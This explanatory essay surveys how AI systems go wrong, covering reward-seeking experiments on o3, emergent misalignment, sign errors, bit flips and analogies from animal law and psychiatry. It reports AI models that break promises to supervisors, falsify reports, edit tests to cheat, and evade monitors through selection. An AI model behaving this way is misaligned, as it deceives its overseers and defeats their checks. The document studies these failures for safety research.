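A model trained by reinforcement learning may learn to do whatever it expects to score well, even when this conflicts with what its developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). It is hard to detect because the grader, the automated process that scores the model's output, usually rewards what the developers want. In those cases, a reward-seeking model behaves exactly like one that follows its developers' intentions.

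The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, separated the two by changing what models believed. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and training manuals, in which the grader preferred one style of programming and users preferred the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another on a version with the preferences swapped. Then they gave both copies ordinary programming tasks. If each copy wrote in the style it believed the grader preferred, the model was following the grader.

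The documents had to describe both preferences. A model given documents about only the grader's preference might infer that users shared it and follow it to help them. The researchers also tried the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, and the method identified the right party in most tests.

They applied it to four stages of a single reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, without safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, models from later stages sided more with the grader when its preference conflicted with those of users or OpenAI's leadership, or with a fictional European law. When the documents described conflicts among those other three, the results changed comparatively little during training. The later models had therefore not simply become more responsive to the documents in general.

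The most striking test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. This is how often it broke the promise:

| Stage of training | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. The effect of the belief grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late-stage model also showed a much larger effect in a second test, where it could falsify reports.

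These results show a weakness in using error-incoherence as a guide to misalignment. If all the attempts are treated as one task and a broken promise counts as a failure, the late-stage failures have an error-incoherence of 13% under one belief and 91% under the other. Yet the same tendency to follow the grader probably explains both figures. Researchers can detect that tendency only by changing what the model believes, not by repeating the same test.

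Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained in a way that led them to cheat on programming tasks by editing the tests. The grader's supposed preference had an average effect of 86 percentage points in the model based on gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original model. In the model based on Kimi K2.5, the effect was 15 points, compared with 2 in the original.

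The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the increase was less clear on two of the four main sets. Training on false documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. Safety training might have reduced the effect, although a reward-seeking model could respond by learning when the grader checks for honesty. Related behaviour also occurs in finished models. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same surrounding software.

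None of this contradicts the Hot Mess experiments. Hägele and colleagues believed the rewards behind their tasks were well specified, and they expected that where a reward is badly specified, the resulting bias would come to dominate as models improve and other errors shrink. They also concluded that research on badly chosen rewards deserves relatively more attention. The same agent could fail erratically during a long task and then reliably cheat on the test at the end.

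### What each remedy can fix

| Remedy | Erratic failures | Consistent failures |
|---|---|---|
| Combining repeated attempts | Reduces them if the mistakes are independent | Leaves them in place |
| Flagging disagreement between attempts | Detects many of them | Misses them |
| Checking the result against an outside standard | Catches them if the standard covers them | Catches them, unless the model has learned to satisfy the check |
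| Correcting the reward, data or instructions | Helps if these cause the variation | Can remove the cause |
| Limiting access and keeping backups | Limits the damage | Limits the damage, unless the model finds a way around |

Making a model less random is not on the list because it can turn an erratic failure into a consistent one. If an engineer locks the erratic thermometer at its first reading, the variance disappears but the error is still 3°C. Likewise, making a language model always choose the most likely token makes its answers more repeatable but doesn't make them right. Repeatability does help engineers reproduce a fault and look for its cause.

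An outside check works against both erratic and consistent failure when the model had no part in shaping it. A pharmacy's table of maximum doses will stop a dangerously high dose whether the model prescribes one once a year or every day. The check is weaker if developers also use it as a training reward, because the model may learn to pass it without prescribing the right dose. For example, it could keep every dose just under the maximum, even for patients who need far less.

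## Small faults that redirect a whole system

A model can gradually learn the wrong aim, such as getting its grader's approval, but one small fault can also change a system's aim and leave its skills intact. Such faults are unusual. Nearly all of a car's navigation program consists of maps and route-finding, so a random fault will probably land there and make the directions worse. But if the destination is off by one letter, the program gives excellent directions to the wrong town. That error is harder to notice because every turn looks sensible.

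### OpenAI's sign error

In 2019, OpenAI was training GPT-2, one of its early language models, to continue book passages in a positive tone. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) describes the method, an early version of RLHF in which raters picked the best of four continuations.

Training on the reward model's score alone would have led to incoherent text that happened to score well, so the researchers subtracted a penalty for drifting away from ordinary writing. For a passage *x* and a continuation *y*, the training maximised

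*R*(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) − β log(π(*y*|*x*) / ρ(*y*|*x*)).

Here *r* is the reward model's score, π is the probability that the model in training writes *y*, ρ is the probability that the original model would have written it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The model that maximises *R* writes each continuation with a probability proportional to ρ × e^(*r*/β). Suppose β is 0.5 and the original model was equally likely to write a cheerful sentence and an obscene one. If the cheerful sentence scores 1 and the obscene one scores −1, the trained model writes the cheerful one about 55 times as often as the obscene one.

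Negating all of *R* gives −*r* + β log(π/ρ), which turns the penalty into a bonus for strange text. If the model always wrote one string of nonsense that the original model would write once in a trillion attempts, the bonus would be about 14, far more than the difference of 2 between the two sentences. The model would produce gibberish, and anyone who read its output would suspect a bug.

According to Ziegler and colleagues, a flipped reward usually has this effect. But the bug they introduced when reorganising their code also flipped the sign of the penalty. This second flip cancelled the first one's effect on the penalty, leaving −*r* − β log(π/ρ). The model still had to write ordinary English, but in the example above it would now write the obscene sentence 55 times as often as the cheerful one.

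OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a bug that flipped the sign of the reward, which trained a model to write what human raters would score lowest. The raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening passage. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. The post calls the result "maximally bad output" and suggests that letting any rater stop the training could have prevented it.

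### Emergent misalignment

Training data can redirect a model even when the training code is correct. In 2025, Betley and colleagues further trained a well-behaved language model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts that the model began praising dictators and recommending crimes in answer to questions unrelated to programming, a phenomenon researchers call emergent misalignment.

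Misaligned answers made up 20% of the total on eight selected questions, but only 6% on 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance. Most answers stayed normal, unlike the output of OpenAI's reversed model. An answer counted as misaligned only if a judge model rated it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, so the misaligned answers were not garbled.

Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same insecure code presented as material for a security course, and the effect largely disappeared. The code itself apparently mattered less than what it implied about the kind of person who would write it.

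This fits the leading explanation, developed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Pre-training teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, including villains, and a narrow set of harmful examples can make it adopt one of these characters everywhere. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four openly available models by strengthening or weakening individual features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to a concept or character. Strengthening one feature made as many as 62% of a well-behaved model's answers misaligned, and adjusting features in misaligned models brought them almost back to normal.

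Nadaf looked for such a character before any harmful training. A 14-billion-parameter model read the same answers twice, once after the speaker was described as reckless and once after the speaker was described as careful. The differences in its internal activity were similar across four unrelated subjects. When Nadaf blocked this pattern throughout harmful training, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Adding the pattern to the model before harmful training made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. Blocking the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so it isn't yet a practical repair.

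Nadaf's results also weaken part of the original finding, because they don't reproduce the contrast that Betley and colleagues found between training on insecure code and training on the same code with an educational purpose. In this model, insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and the educational version led to them 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. But the first training step pushed the model slightly harder towards misalignment when the code had no educational purpose.

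*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful training also damages a model's ability to keep its characters distinct. If so, the model is partly broken as well as redirected, which would fit the contradictory self-descriptions that Graham and colleagues got from a model trained on insecure code.

### Flipped bits

The smallest fault a computer can have is a flipped bit, a 0 that becomes a 1 or the reverse. Stephen Wender of Los Alamos National Laboratory explained one cause to Laird in *Ask an Expert*. A cosmic ray strikes an atom in the atmosphere and produces neutrons. One of these may knock a silicon atom out of place in a chip, and the moving atom leaves a trail of electric charge that can flip a bit. Neutron intensity is about 300 times as high at 40,000 feet as at sea level, so a device that fails once a year on the ground would fail about once a day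 in flight. The failure rate per bit fell for years but seems to be rising in the newest chips, whose features are smaller than five nanometres. Karamat (2025) notes in *BitFlipScope* that worn hardware and deliberate attacks can also flip bits.

Silent data corruption escapes notice because the corrupted value is still a number, so the chip keeps calculating with it. Many memory chips store extra bits that let the hardware find and repair a single flipped bit, so *ReaLM* (2025) treats memory faults as manageable. It also treats permanent defects as fairly easy to detect, which leaves momentary errors in the arithmetic as the remaining problem. These are harder to spot in a language model because users already expect it to be wrong sometimes and have no reason to suspect the chip.

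Researchers cause such errors on purpose to find out what they do. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped one bit per run in three small open models on 13 kinds of task. Averaged over the models, accuracy fell by at most about five percentage points on any task. Errors in the early and middle layers often faded as later layers processed them, while errors in the last three or four layers did more damage.

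The damage depended mainly on which bit flipped. The models stored each number in 16 bits, with one for the sign, five for the exponent (which sets the number's scale) and ten for its digits. Flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.5 into 32,768. Flips in that position cut one model's accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions from 84% to 63%, while flips in any other position left it above 80%.

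Reversing the sign of one of a model's billions of parameters usually does little, because the others outweigh it. But a reversed sign in OpenAI's training code changed the direction of every update.

Some bit flips do much more damage than average. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports 500 trials on a model with 125 million weights, each with about three in every 10,000 bits flipped at random. The model's ability to predict text collapsed in 26 trials, and in some of those a single flipped bit was enough to cause the damage. But a collapsed model produces nonsense rather than pursuing a new aim.

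In experiments by Huang and colleagues, one model sometimes switched from English to Chinese, which was the closest any model came to being redirected. But the tests measured correct answers, so they could have missed a subtler change in a model's goal.

### The Airbus A320 recall

On October 30, 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230, an Airbus A320, was cruising at 35,000 feet from Cancún to Newark when its nose suddenly dropped. The autopilot corrected the dive within about five seconds, after the plane had lost roughly 100 feet, and the crew diverted to Tampa. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* reports 22 minor injuries.

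On an A320, computers called ELACs move the elevators, the surfaces on the tail that raise or lower the nose. *Single Event Upset*, an article by Belgian space-weather scientists at SIDC, says Airbus tested possible causes in a simulator with real aircraft parts and ruled out everything except a bit flip from radiation. Airbus (2025) blamed "intense solar radiation", but no solar particle storm was under way that day, so a cosmic ray from beyond the solar system is more likely.

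The weakness was in a new version of the ELAC software. Airbus warned that in the worst case an uncommanded elevator movement could load the aircraft beyond what its structure can withstand. On November 28, European and American regulators ordered airlines to fix the affected aircraft before flying them again. Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025) reported that about 6,000 aircraft were affected, or 60% of the A320-family aircraft in service. Most only had to go back to the previous version of the software, but about 1,000 older ones needed different hardware.

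FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* reports that the faulty version was itself meant to protect against loss of control in flight. Aviation software normally guards critical data against flipped bits, for example by storing three copies. One participant in the online discussion *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall* guessed that the developers had added a function without protecting its data. The cause was still unconfirmed in January 2026. The NTSB's preliminary report from that month, reproduced in *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026), listed the software design only as a possible contributing factor.

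If Airbus is right, the elevators worked properly but carried out a wrong command. The autopilot could bring the aircraft back to its altitude because its target was still correct. If the fault had changed the target, the autopilot would have flown smoothly to the wrong altitude, as the one on Germanwings Flight 9525 did after the co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, selected 100 feet.

### Whether a sign error could be catastrophic

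Some people fear that a bug like OpenAI's could occur in a far more capable system. If the system's goal described everything humans value, one wrong sign could make it pursue whatever humans hate most, which might be worse than extinction. People with this fear point out that a leading company has already made this mistake, and that the second flip prevented the gibberish that would normally have exposed it.

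Sceptics reply that developers would notice and switch the system off, because a model with a reversed reward behaves badly early in training, long before it could learn to deceive anyone or resist being stopped. This argument is strongest for a system that starts training with no skills. GPT-2 could already write fluently when its reward training began, and current models are far more capable at that stage. An agent that can run programs during training could do serious harm overnight. Monitoring during training also would not help if a faulty update reversed the sign after the system was in use.

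Sceptics also argue that most serious bugs just break a system. For example, developers sometimes reward a model for trying new strategies. If that reward changed sign, the model would stop exploring and learn very little. The worst outcome requires everything else to work, including an accurate description of human values, which nobody knows how to write. Even the 2019 output was "maximally bad" only by the standard in the raters' instructions, and it mainly harmed the raters, who had to read it.

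The remaining disagreement is about tiny probabilities. A one-in-a-million chance of something worse than extinction might justify a good deal of caution, but nobody has evidence that could distinguish that chance from one in a billion.

The sceptics seem right that a pure sign error is an unlikely cause of disaster. Emergent misalignment is more worrying because it can occur without an exact description of human values and leaves most answers normal. If 6% of a model's answers are misaligned, a developer who reads ten of them has a 54% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

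### Goals that one error can't reverse

*Separation from hyperexistential risk*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, proposes designing systems so that no simple error could make them seek an outcome worse than death. If *V* stands for everything people value, a single sign error could turn a system that maximises *V* into one that maximises −*V*.

An obvious remedy is to give the system the goal *U* = *V* + *W*, where *W* makes some meaningless event count as the worst thing possible, such as a particular string of characters appearing on paper. If a fault reversed *U*, the system would fill the universe with paper bearing that string. This might still kill everyone, but the system would have no reason to torture them.

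Arbital rejects this remedy because a capable system would probably delete *W* from its goal. Nobody would have a reason to produce the paper if *W* did not single it out, so deleting *W* is the easiest way to keep the paper from being produced. A possible repair is to have *W* penalize an unimportant event that would sometimes happen anyway, with just enough weight that the system makes a small effort to prevent it.

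Both versions protect only against a fault that reverses the whole sum. OpenAI's bug reversed only one of two terms. Here, that would produce −*V* + *W*, in which *W* offers no protection.

An idea credited to the researcher Stuart Armstrong uses multiplication instead. Let *G* measure how good the world is, from 0 to 1, and let *X* be a trivial switch that the system can set to 1 or −1. If the goal is *X* × *G*, a working system sets *X* to 1 and a reversed system sets it to −1, but both make *G* as large as possible. An error in how the system calculates *G* could still be disastrous.

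Arbital's deeper solution is to leave the dangerous information out of the goal. An early system would do limited tasks and avoid side effects that its operators had not approved, so its goal would not need to describe what people fear more than death. If the system learned from labelled examples, people would give death and everything worse the same label. OpenAI's instructions did nearly the opposite by singling out one kind of text for very low ratings, so the reversed model was rewarded highly for producing that text.

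One reader objected that any method of learning what people value must also reveal what they hate, because values come from comparisons. Another pointed out that a system indifferent between death and something worse would choose badly if it had to pick one.

Keeping descriptions of the worst outcomes out of a language model is much harder than keeping them out of its reward, because the model learns them in pre-training, before anyone gives it a goal. Vetter and colleagues traced the features behind emergent misalignment to pre-training web pages about villains, domination and harmful agency.

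## Comparisons with faults in animals and people

People relied on animals and each other long before they relied on computers, and animals and people can both cause unintended harm. Writers on AI borrow from animal law, biology and psychiatry to explain how capable systems go wrong. Nuclear forces and airlines also have long experience of relying on people who make mistakes.

### Animals that do harm without malice

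In 1957, an English court ruled on a case in which a circus elephant, frightened by a small barking dog, knocked over a booth and injured a performer inside. The judge thought the well-trained elephant was no more dangerous than a cow, but the circus still had to pay because the law classed elephants as a wild species.

This is strict liability, which means someone has to pay for harm even if they were not careless. The *Animals Act 1971* replaced the older court-made rules in England and Wales but kept a similar distinction. Its section on *Strict liability for damage done by animals* makes the keeper of a dangerous species liable for any damage the animal does, with a few exceptions. Exchange Chambers' *Claims under the Animals Act 1971 and how to defeat them* quotes the definition of a dangerous species, which is one that is not commonly domesticated in the British Islands and whose adults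 are likely to do severe damage unless restrained. For other animals, the keeper is usually liable only if the harm came from an unusual characteristic the keeper knew about.

The lighter rule dates back at least to the Babylonian laws of Hammurabi, from about 1750 BC. If an ox gored a passer-by to death, the owner owed nothing unless they knew that it gored people and had neither padded its horns nor tied it up.

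Scherer (2016), in *Digital Analogues (Intro)*, suggests treating risky AI systems, such as autonomous weapons, like wild animals, and harmless or well-proven ones like domestic animals. Nichols, in the *William & Mary Business Law Review*, argues for applying animal rules to AI because companies could then foresee their liability and courts would have precedents to follow. But those precedents can change. In April 2025, New York's highest court reversed a rule that had barred people from suing the owner of a domestic animal for ordinary negligence. According to the New York Appellate Digest (2025), a victim can now prove either that the owner was careless or that the owner knew, or should have known, that the animal was vicious.

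In *Why robots should not be treated like animals* (2018), Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio reject the comparison between robots and animals. They argue that an animal's owner trains something that nature supplied, whereas people create the whole robot, understand its circuits completely and write its instructions. They would hold manufacturers liable because robots are unpredictable products. In *Are robots like animals?* (2019), Danaher replies that large teams build robots from ready-made parts, that nobody involved fully understands the result, and that some of the software is opaque to everyone.

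Danaher's reply is stronger for language models than it was for the robots of 2019, since nobody writes a model's weights by hand. But Johnson and Verdicchio are right that someone made the system. Animal law places liability mainly on the keeper. For an AI agent, the keeper may be a small business that rents access to a model and can't inspect or retrain it. The model's developer can do both, so a rule that held only the business liable would leave out the party best able to fix the fault.

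The test of what the keeper knew also works differently for AI. If one copy of a model deletes a customer's files, its developer learns something about every copy, whereas a keeper learns little about other spaniels when one bites.

In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes sorting cases into three categories by how the person and the agent worked together. In the first, the person used the agent purely as a tool, and the ordinary law on defective products and inadequate warnings would apply. The second covers joint planning, and the third covers cases where the agent drifted into harm by itself.

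### Kate Darling's case for the comparison

Kate Darling, a robot ethicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compares robots to animals in her book *The New Breed*. She told Kozlov, in *What Our Pets Can Tell Us About Our Future With Robots*, that animals also sense, decide and learn autonomously, and that people have dealt with such things before. In an interview with Selinger (2021), *How We Treat Animals Will Inform Our Future With Robots*, she said that blaming a runaway robot is as absurd as blaming a tiger that a negligent zookeeper let escape. InsideHook recounts her discussion of 15th-century trials in which animals had attorneys. People gave up such trials because an animal can't bear human responsibility, and Darling thinks a robot can't either.

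Darling also uses the comparison with animals to calm the fear that machines will replace people. In Freethink's *Meet MIT's Kate Darling*, she pointed out that oxen, horses and carrier pigeons were useful because their skills were so different from ours. They transformed farming and transport without turning against people. She added that artificial superintelligence was nowhere close.

Her argument about responsibility holds up better than her argument about replacement, because language models write, program and do research, which is much of what educated people do for a living. Unlike a tiger in a zoo, an AI system can also read the rules meant to contain it and falsely report that its safeguards are in place.

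### Pomeranians, pit bulls, foxes and wolves

In July 2026, Jordi Weinstock, a lecturer at Harvard Law School, described a "Canine Agentic Framework" in Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf*. He developed it with the law professor Jonathan Zittrain and Josh Joseph, chief AI scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. It grades agents by how dangerous they are and by their domesticity, which means their tie to a responsible party or how far anyone can control them. These are Weinstock's examples:

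| | Clear owner | No clear owner |
|---|---|---|
| **Less dangerous** | Pomeranian: an airline's chatbot offers a discount that the airline doesn't want to honour | Fox: an agent spreads false rumours about a person who rejected its code |
| **More dangerous** | Pit bull: a military AI system | Wolf: an agent empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet |

Weinstock worries most about the AI agents he compares to wolves. He expects agents to create and direct other agents through so many layers that nobody can trace a harmful act back to a person. He expects others to keep running long after their owners have forgotten them, like stray dogs. He suggests that a bank's website could turn away any agent that doesn't identify its owner, as a dog's collar does, while a shop could let unidentified agents browse but not buy. Some academics have proposed a legal status that would let people sue an agent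 directly, which Weinstock compares to incorporating a company.

Domesticity combines having an owner with being under that owner's control, and the first is possible without the second. The circus elephant had a clear owner who could not control it when it mattered, and the same was true of Uber's test car. A dog's breed is also fixed, while an agent's dangerousness can change in an afternoon. A harmless customer service agent becomes far more dangerous once somebody lets it make payments. Any grade would therefore have to depend on the agent's current permissions, and an owner could lower it by removing some of them.

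The comparison is least useful for wolves. Scherer's example of a wild animal is a pet wolf that kills a neighbour's chickens, and its owner pays, but Weinstock's wolf has no owner, so nobody can be held strictly liable. The collar is therefore the most useful part of the proposal, because it has to be in place before the harm occurs.

### Cells that repair or destroy themselves

Animals' bodies also tolerate faults. Almost every cell carries its instructions in DNA, which has two strands and a four-letter code. Each letter pairs with a particular letter on the opposite strand, so a cell can rebuild one strand from the other. Chemical accidents damage the DNA in each cell thousands of times a day. When the damage affects only one strand, enzymes cut out the bad stretch and use the intact strand as a template to fill the gap. A break through both strands is more dangerous. The cell can sometimes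 copy the missing part from a duplicate of the DNA, but it may have to join the loose ends and lose some letters.

Cells also correct mistakes in copying DNA. In round numbers, the enzyme that copies DNA adds a wrong letter about once in every 100,000 letters. It checks each letter as it goes and removes about 99 out of 100 mistakes, and a separate repair system then finds about 99 out of 100 of the rest. A new human cell needs about six billion letters, so the enzyme would make about 60,000 mistakes. About 600 would remain after the first check and about six after the second.

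When a cell is too badly damaged to repair, a protein called p53 can stop it from dividing and, if the damage persists, trigger its self-destruction. The cell cuts up its own DNA and proteins, and other cells consume the remains. The body has tens of trillions of cells, so losing one hardly matters.

But such a defence can do harm if it is too sensitive. Researchers reported in 2002 that mice with an overactive form of p53 developed few tumours but aged early and died younger than normal mice.

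Cancer develops when faults accumulate in the body's defences. A mutation in a repair gene makes further mutations more likely, and one of these may disable p53, which is faulty in about half of human cancers. The mutations are largely random, but they affect which cells survive. A damaged cell that responds to the signal to die leaves no descendants, while one that doesn't respond keeps dividing. Over many years, this selects for cells that can get past the defences.

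Cancer cells have no plan, but selection alone can make them able to evade the body's safeguards. Training can similarly produce models that evade a monitor if developers correct every model version it catches and keep the versions it misses. A model therefore doesn't have to intend deception to end up with behaviour that the monitor can't detect.

The comparison is weaker for repair. A cell has to repair itself with machinery that the same damage may have broken, but a developer can restore a model from an intact copy of its weights kept on a separate computer.

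### A psychiatric manual for machines

Watson and Hessami (2025), in *Psychopathia Machinalis*, borrow from psychiatry instead. Their framework describes 32 AI dysfunctions in seven groups, in the style of a diagnostic manual, with symptoms, presumed causes, human parallels and possible remedies. These are the groups, with one example of each:

| Group | Example | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
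| Epistemic | Synthetic Confabulation | Invents plausible falsehoods |
| Cognitive | Obsessive-Computational Disorder | Gets stuck in useless loops of reasoning |
| Alignment | Parasitic Hyperempathy | Puts a user's comfort before accuracy |
| Ontological | Hallucination of Origin | Invents a personal history |
| Tool and interface | Tool–Interface Decontextualization | Loses context when it passes instructions to a tool |
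| Memetic | Contagious Misalignment Syndrome | Spreads misalignment to connected systems |
| Revaluation | Terminal Value Rebinding | Gradually changes what its goal means |

Watson and Hessami call their framework "analogical, not literal" and don't claim that machines suffer or are conscious. Ashrafian considers the question literally in *Can Artificial Intelligences Suffer from Mental Illness?* and concludes that an AI would need some level of consciousness, sentience and rationality to be mentally ill.

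Watson and Hessami claim that a shared vocabulary would help people recognise failures, anticipate new ones and choose remedies. They include only persistent patterns that seriously impair a system, not isolated errors or simple bugs. They considered engineering methods such as fault trees, which trace a failure back to its possible causes, but preferred psychiatry because it deals with lasting patterns of behaviour in a complex system, the brain.

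To test whether people could apply the categories consistently, they gave 12 colleagues 20 short descriptions of real incidents and asked them to choose among three diagnoses for each. On average, participants chose the most popular diagnosis 83.8% of the time. That figure overstates their agreement, because 12 people guessing at random among three options would choose the group's most popular answer about 48% of the time. Two self-described experts reached a kappa of 0.70, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The paper describes these results as preliminary.

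People can also agree on a diagnosis that has little to do with the cause. One of the incidents was the collapse of Knight Capital's trading system in August 2012, which lost the firm $440 million in 45 minutes. Participants had to choose between false pattern-finding, output that degrades into self-amplifying chaos, and pursuit of the opposite of the system's goals. In fact, a technician had failed to install new code on one of eight servers, where a reused setting then switched on an obsolete program. "Self-amplifying chaos" might describe the trades, but it wouldn't lead an engineer to the server, because the framework classifies failures without locating the faults that cause them.

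### Whether a mind can be disordered in a sound brain

Philosophers of psychiatry have used computers to explain mental illness. Some critics of psychiatry argue that a mental disorder without a brain disorder isn't a real disorder. The philosopher David Papineau replied by imagining a bug in Microsoft Word that deletes any passage the user tries to double-space, on both a PC and a Macintosh. Nothing is wrong with either machine, yet the software has plainly malfunctioned. Papineau and Jerome Wakefield, another theorist of mental disorder, argue that a mind can likewise malfunction while its brain works properly.

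*Why Mental Disorders are not Like Software Bugs* (Fagerberg, 2022) argues that the analogy between mental disorders and software bugs fails. A failure to do something is a dysfunction only in a thing whose function is to do it. People can't fly by flapping their arms, but their arms aren't defective, because arms aren't for flying. The function of computer hardware is to carry out whatever code it receives. Double-spacing text, for example, is a function of the software alone, and the people who designed the chip may never have thought of it.

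This separation is possible because different people designed the hardware and the software for different purposes. Nobody designed the mind separately and then installed it in the brain. Fear helped our ancestors escape predators, and natural selection favoured brains that produced it, so producing fear is a function of the brain. If a person's fear malfunctions, their brain is failing at one of its functions. Fagerberg concludes that every mental disorder is also a brain disorder.

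One objection is that people learn many mental skills, such as reading. Fagerberg answers that learning also works by changing the brain, so there is still no separately written program. Another response is to define mental disorders by social norms and brain disorders by biological function. Fagerberg concedes that one could then occur without the other, but "disorder" would have two meanings, and critics could still say that mental disorders aren't real in the medical sense.

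*Are mental dysfunctions autonomous from brain dysfunctions?* (Jurjako, 2024) examines another of Wakefield's examples. A newly hatched gosling normally attaches itself to the first moving thing it sees, usually its mother. If that thing is a fox, the gosling follows it and dies. Wakefield says the gosling's neurons did exactly what they should and the dysfunction lies in what its mental image represents. Many others say nothing malfunctioned and the gosling was simply in the wrong surroundings, like a person who can't breathe in space. Jurjako accepts Fagerberg's objection to the computer analogy and sees no good reason to describe brain dysfunctions without mentioning what brain states represent.

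The gosling closely resembles the agent that learned to go to one location because the coin was always there during training. In both cases, a learning process worked normally on misleading input and produced a lasting wrong goal.

The analogy with software fits the relation between a language model and its chips, but not the relation between its behaviour and its weights. Chip designers work separately from model developers, so a model can fail on sound chips, as GPT-2 did after the sign error. Nobody writes a model's behaviour separately from its weights. One training process produces both, so in that respect the weights are more like a brain than a chip.

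An evolutionary account of function would give the wrong result for a model that training had selected for flattering its raters. Flattery would count as the model's function, and an honest answer would count as a malfunction. Fagerberg avoids this problem by defining an artefact's function as what its designers intended it to do, much as Avižienis and colleagues do for computer systems.

### How institutions handle unreliable people

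Organisations that can't tolerate human error still assume that people are fallible. The US armed forces screen everyone who works with nuclear weapons through a Personnel Reliability Program, which covers medical history, background and attitude. Screening continues after a person starts work, and supervisors and colleagues must report signs of trouble such as heavy drinking. In 1975 the program removed about 5,000 of its roughly 120,000 members. Screening works only if people pass on what they know, which Andreas Lubitz's doctors did not do before the crash of Germanwings Flight 9525.

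Because screening misses some unsuitable people, the armed forces also have a two-person rule. Nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon, and each of the two people present must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In a Minuteman missile launch centre, two officers must turn their switches at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Normally a second launch centre must also send the command.

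The rule doesn't help if people stop checking. In August 2007, airmen in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. Several people who should have checked the missiles skipped their checks or cut them short, and nobody noticed the warheads for about 36 hours. An employee who approves hundreds of an agent's commands a day without understanding them doesn't serve as the second person the rule requires.

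Airlines limit working hours because tired people make mistakes and are poor judges of how tired they are. In experiments in the 1990s, people who had been awake for about 17 hours performed a coordination task about as badly as they did with a blood alcohol level of 0.05%. US rules limit a crew of two airline pilots to eight or nine hours of flying, depending on when they start, and require ten hours of rest beforehand.

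An AI agent doesn't need sleep, but Hägele and colleagues found that its errors become less consistent as it takes more actions. A company could therefore limit the length of each session and hand the work to a fresh copy, which would need a good record of what the first one did. The right limit might be very different from a human shift. Hamilton's analysis suggests that an agent's failure rate may fall as a task goes on, so frequent restarts could make some agents less reliable, and only tests on a particular agent can show whether they do.

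### What differs when the worker is a model

Screening, paired workers and shift limits all rely on people failing at different times and for different reasons. If one pilot is ill, the other is probably well. But two copies of a model have the same weights and tend to make the same mistakes, so a second copy is a much weaker check than a second person.

People also share a biology that makes many human failures familiar. A supervisor has been tired, angry or drunk, or has at least seen someone who was, and a dog's handler learns what a growl means. A model's errors may come without such warning signs, because it can give a wrong drug dose as fluently as a correct one.

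A model may also act too fast for any handler to step in, whereas a rider can at least feel a horse begin to bolt. Knight Capital lost almost $10 million a minute on average when its trading software malfunctioned, so the firm would have lost nearly $50 million while a supervisor took five minutes to understand the problem.

In other ways, a model is much easier to study than an animal or a person. A developer can repeat a test on a model as often as they like from the same starting point, whereas a dog introduced repeatedly to the same child would remember the earlier meetings. Developers can also change one copy of a model and leave another alone, or give copies opposite beliefs about their grader, as Højmark and colleagues did.

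Developers can also build far more control into AI agents than owners have over pets. Danaher recalls that the neuroscientist José Delgado stopped a charging bull by sending radio signals to electrodes in its brain. Pet owners could in principle carry such a device, but most people would think it cruel. An off switch for an AI agent raises no such objection unless the agent has moral status.

Finally, a developer can restore an earlier version of a model, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering update to GPT-4o. Nobody can do this with a dog that has learned to bite. But restoring a model doesn't undo what it has already done, such as deleting a database. *Agents of Chaos*, a study of agents with memory and access to outside services, warns that small misunderstandings can grow into irreversible actions.

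## Redundancy and shared failures

Using one copy of a model to check another raises an old engineering problem. Since the 1950s, engineers have worked out how much a spare part helps and how quickly shared faults reduce that benefit.

In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (lectures given in 1952, published in 1956), the mathematician John von Neumann asked how to build a reliable machine from parts that sometimes fail. He showed that small errors accumulate. If a memory part has to repeat the same signal at every tick of a clock and gets it wrong on average once in 1,000 ticks, then after 1,000 ticks the signal is right only about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for a random guess. His remedy was to give the same input to several identical machines and accept the output that most of them produce.

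### Voting among three units

Let *r* be the probability that a unit gives the right output, and suppose that three units fail independently. All three are right with probability *r*³. Exactly two are right with probability 3*r*²(1 − *r*), because any one of the three could be the wrong one. A majority vote is therefore right with probability

*R* = *r*³ + 3*r*²(1 − *r*) = 3*r*² − 2*r*³.

If *r* is 0.99, *R* is about 0.9997, so the failure rate drops from 1 in 100 to about 3 in 10,000. If *r* is 0.5, *R* is also 0.5 and voting changes nothing. Below 0.5, voting is less reliable than a single unit, because most of the units are usually wrong. With *r* at 0.4, the vote is right only 35% of the time.

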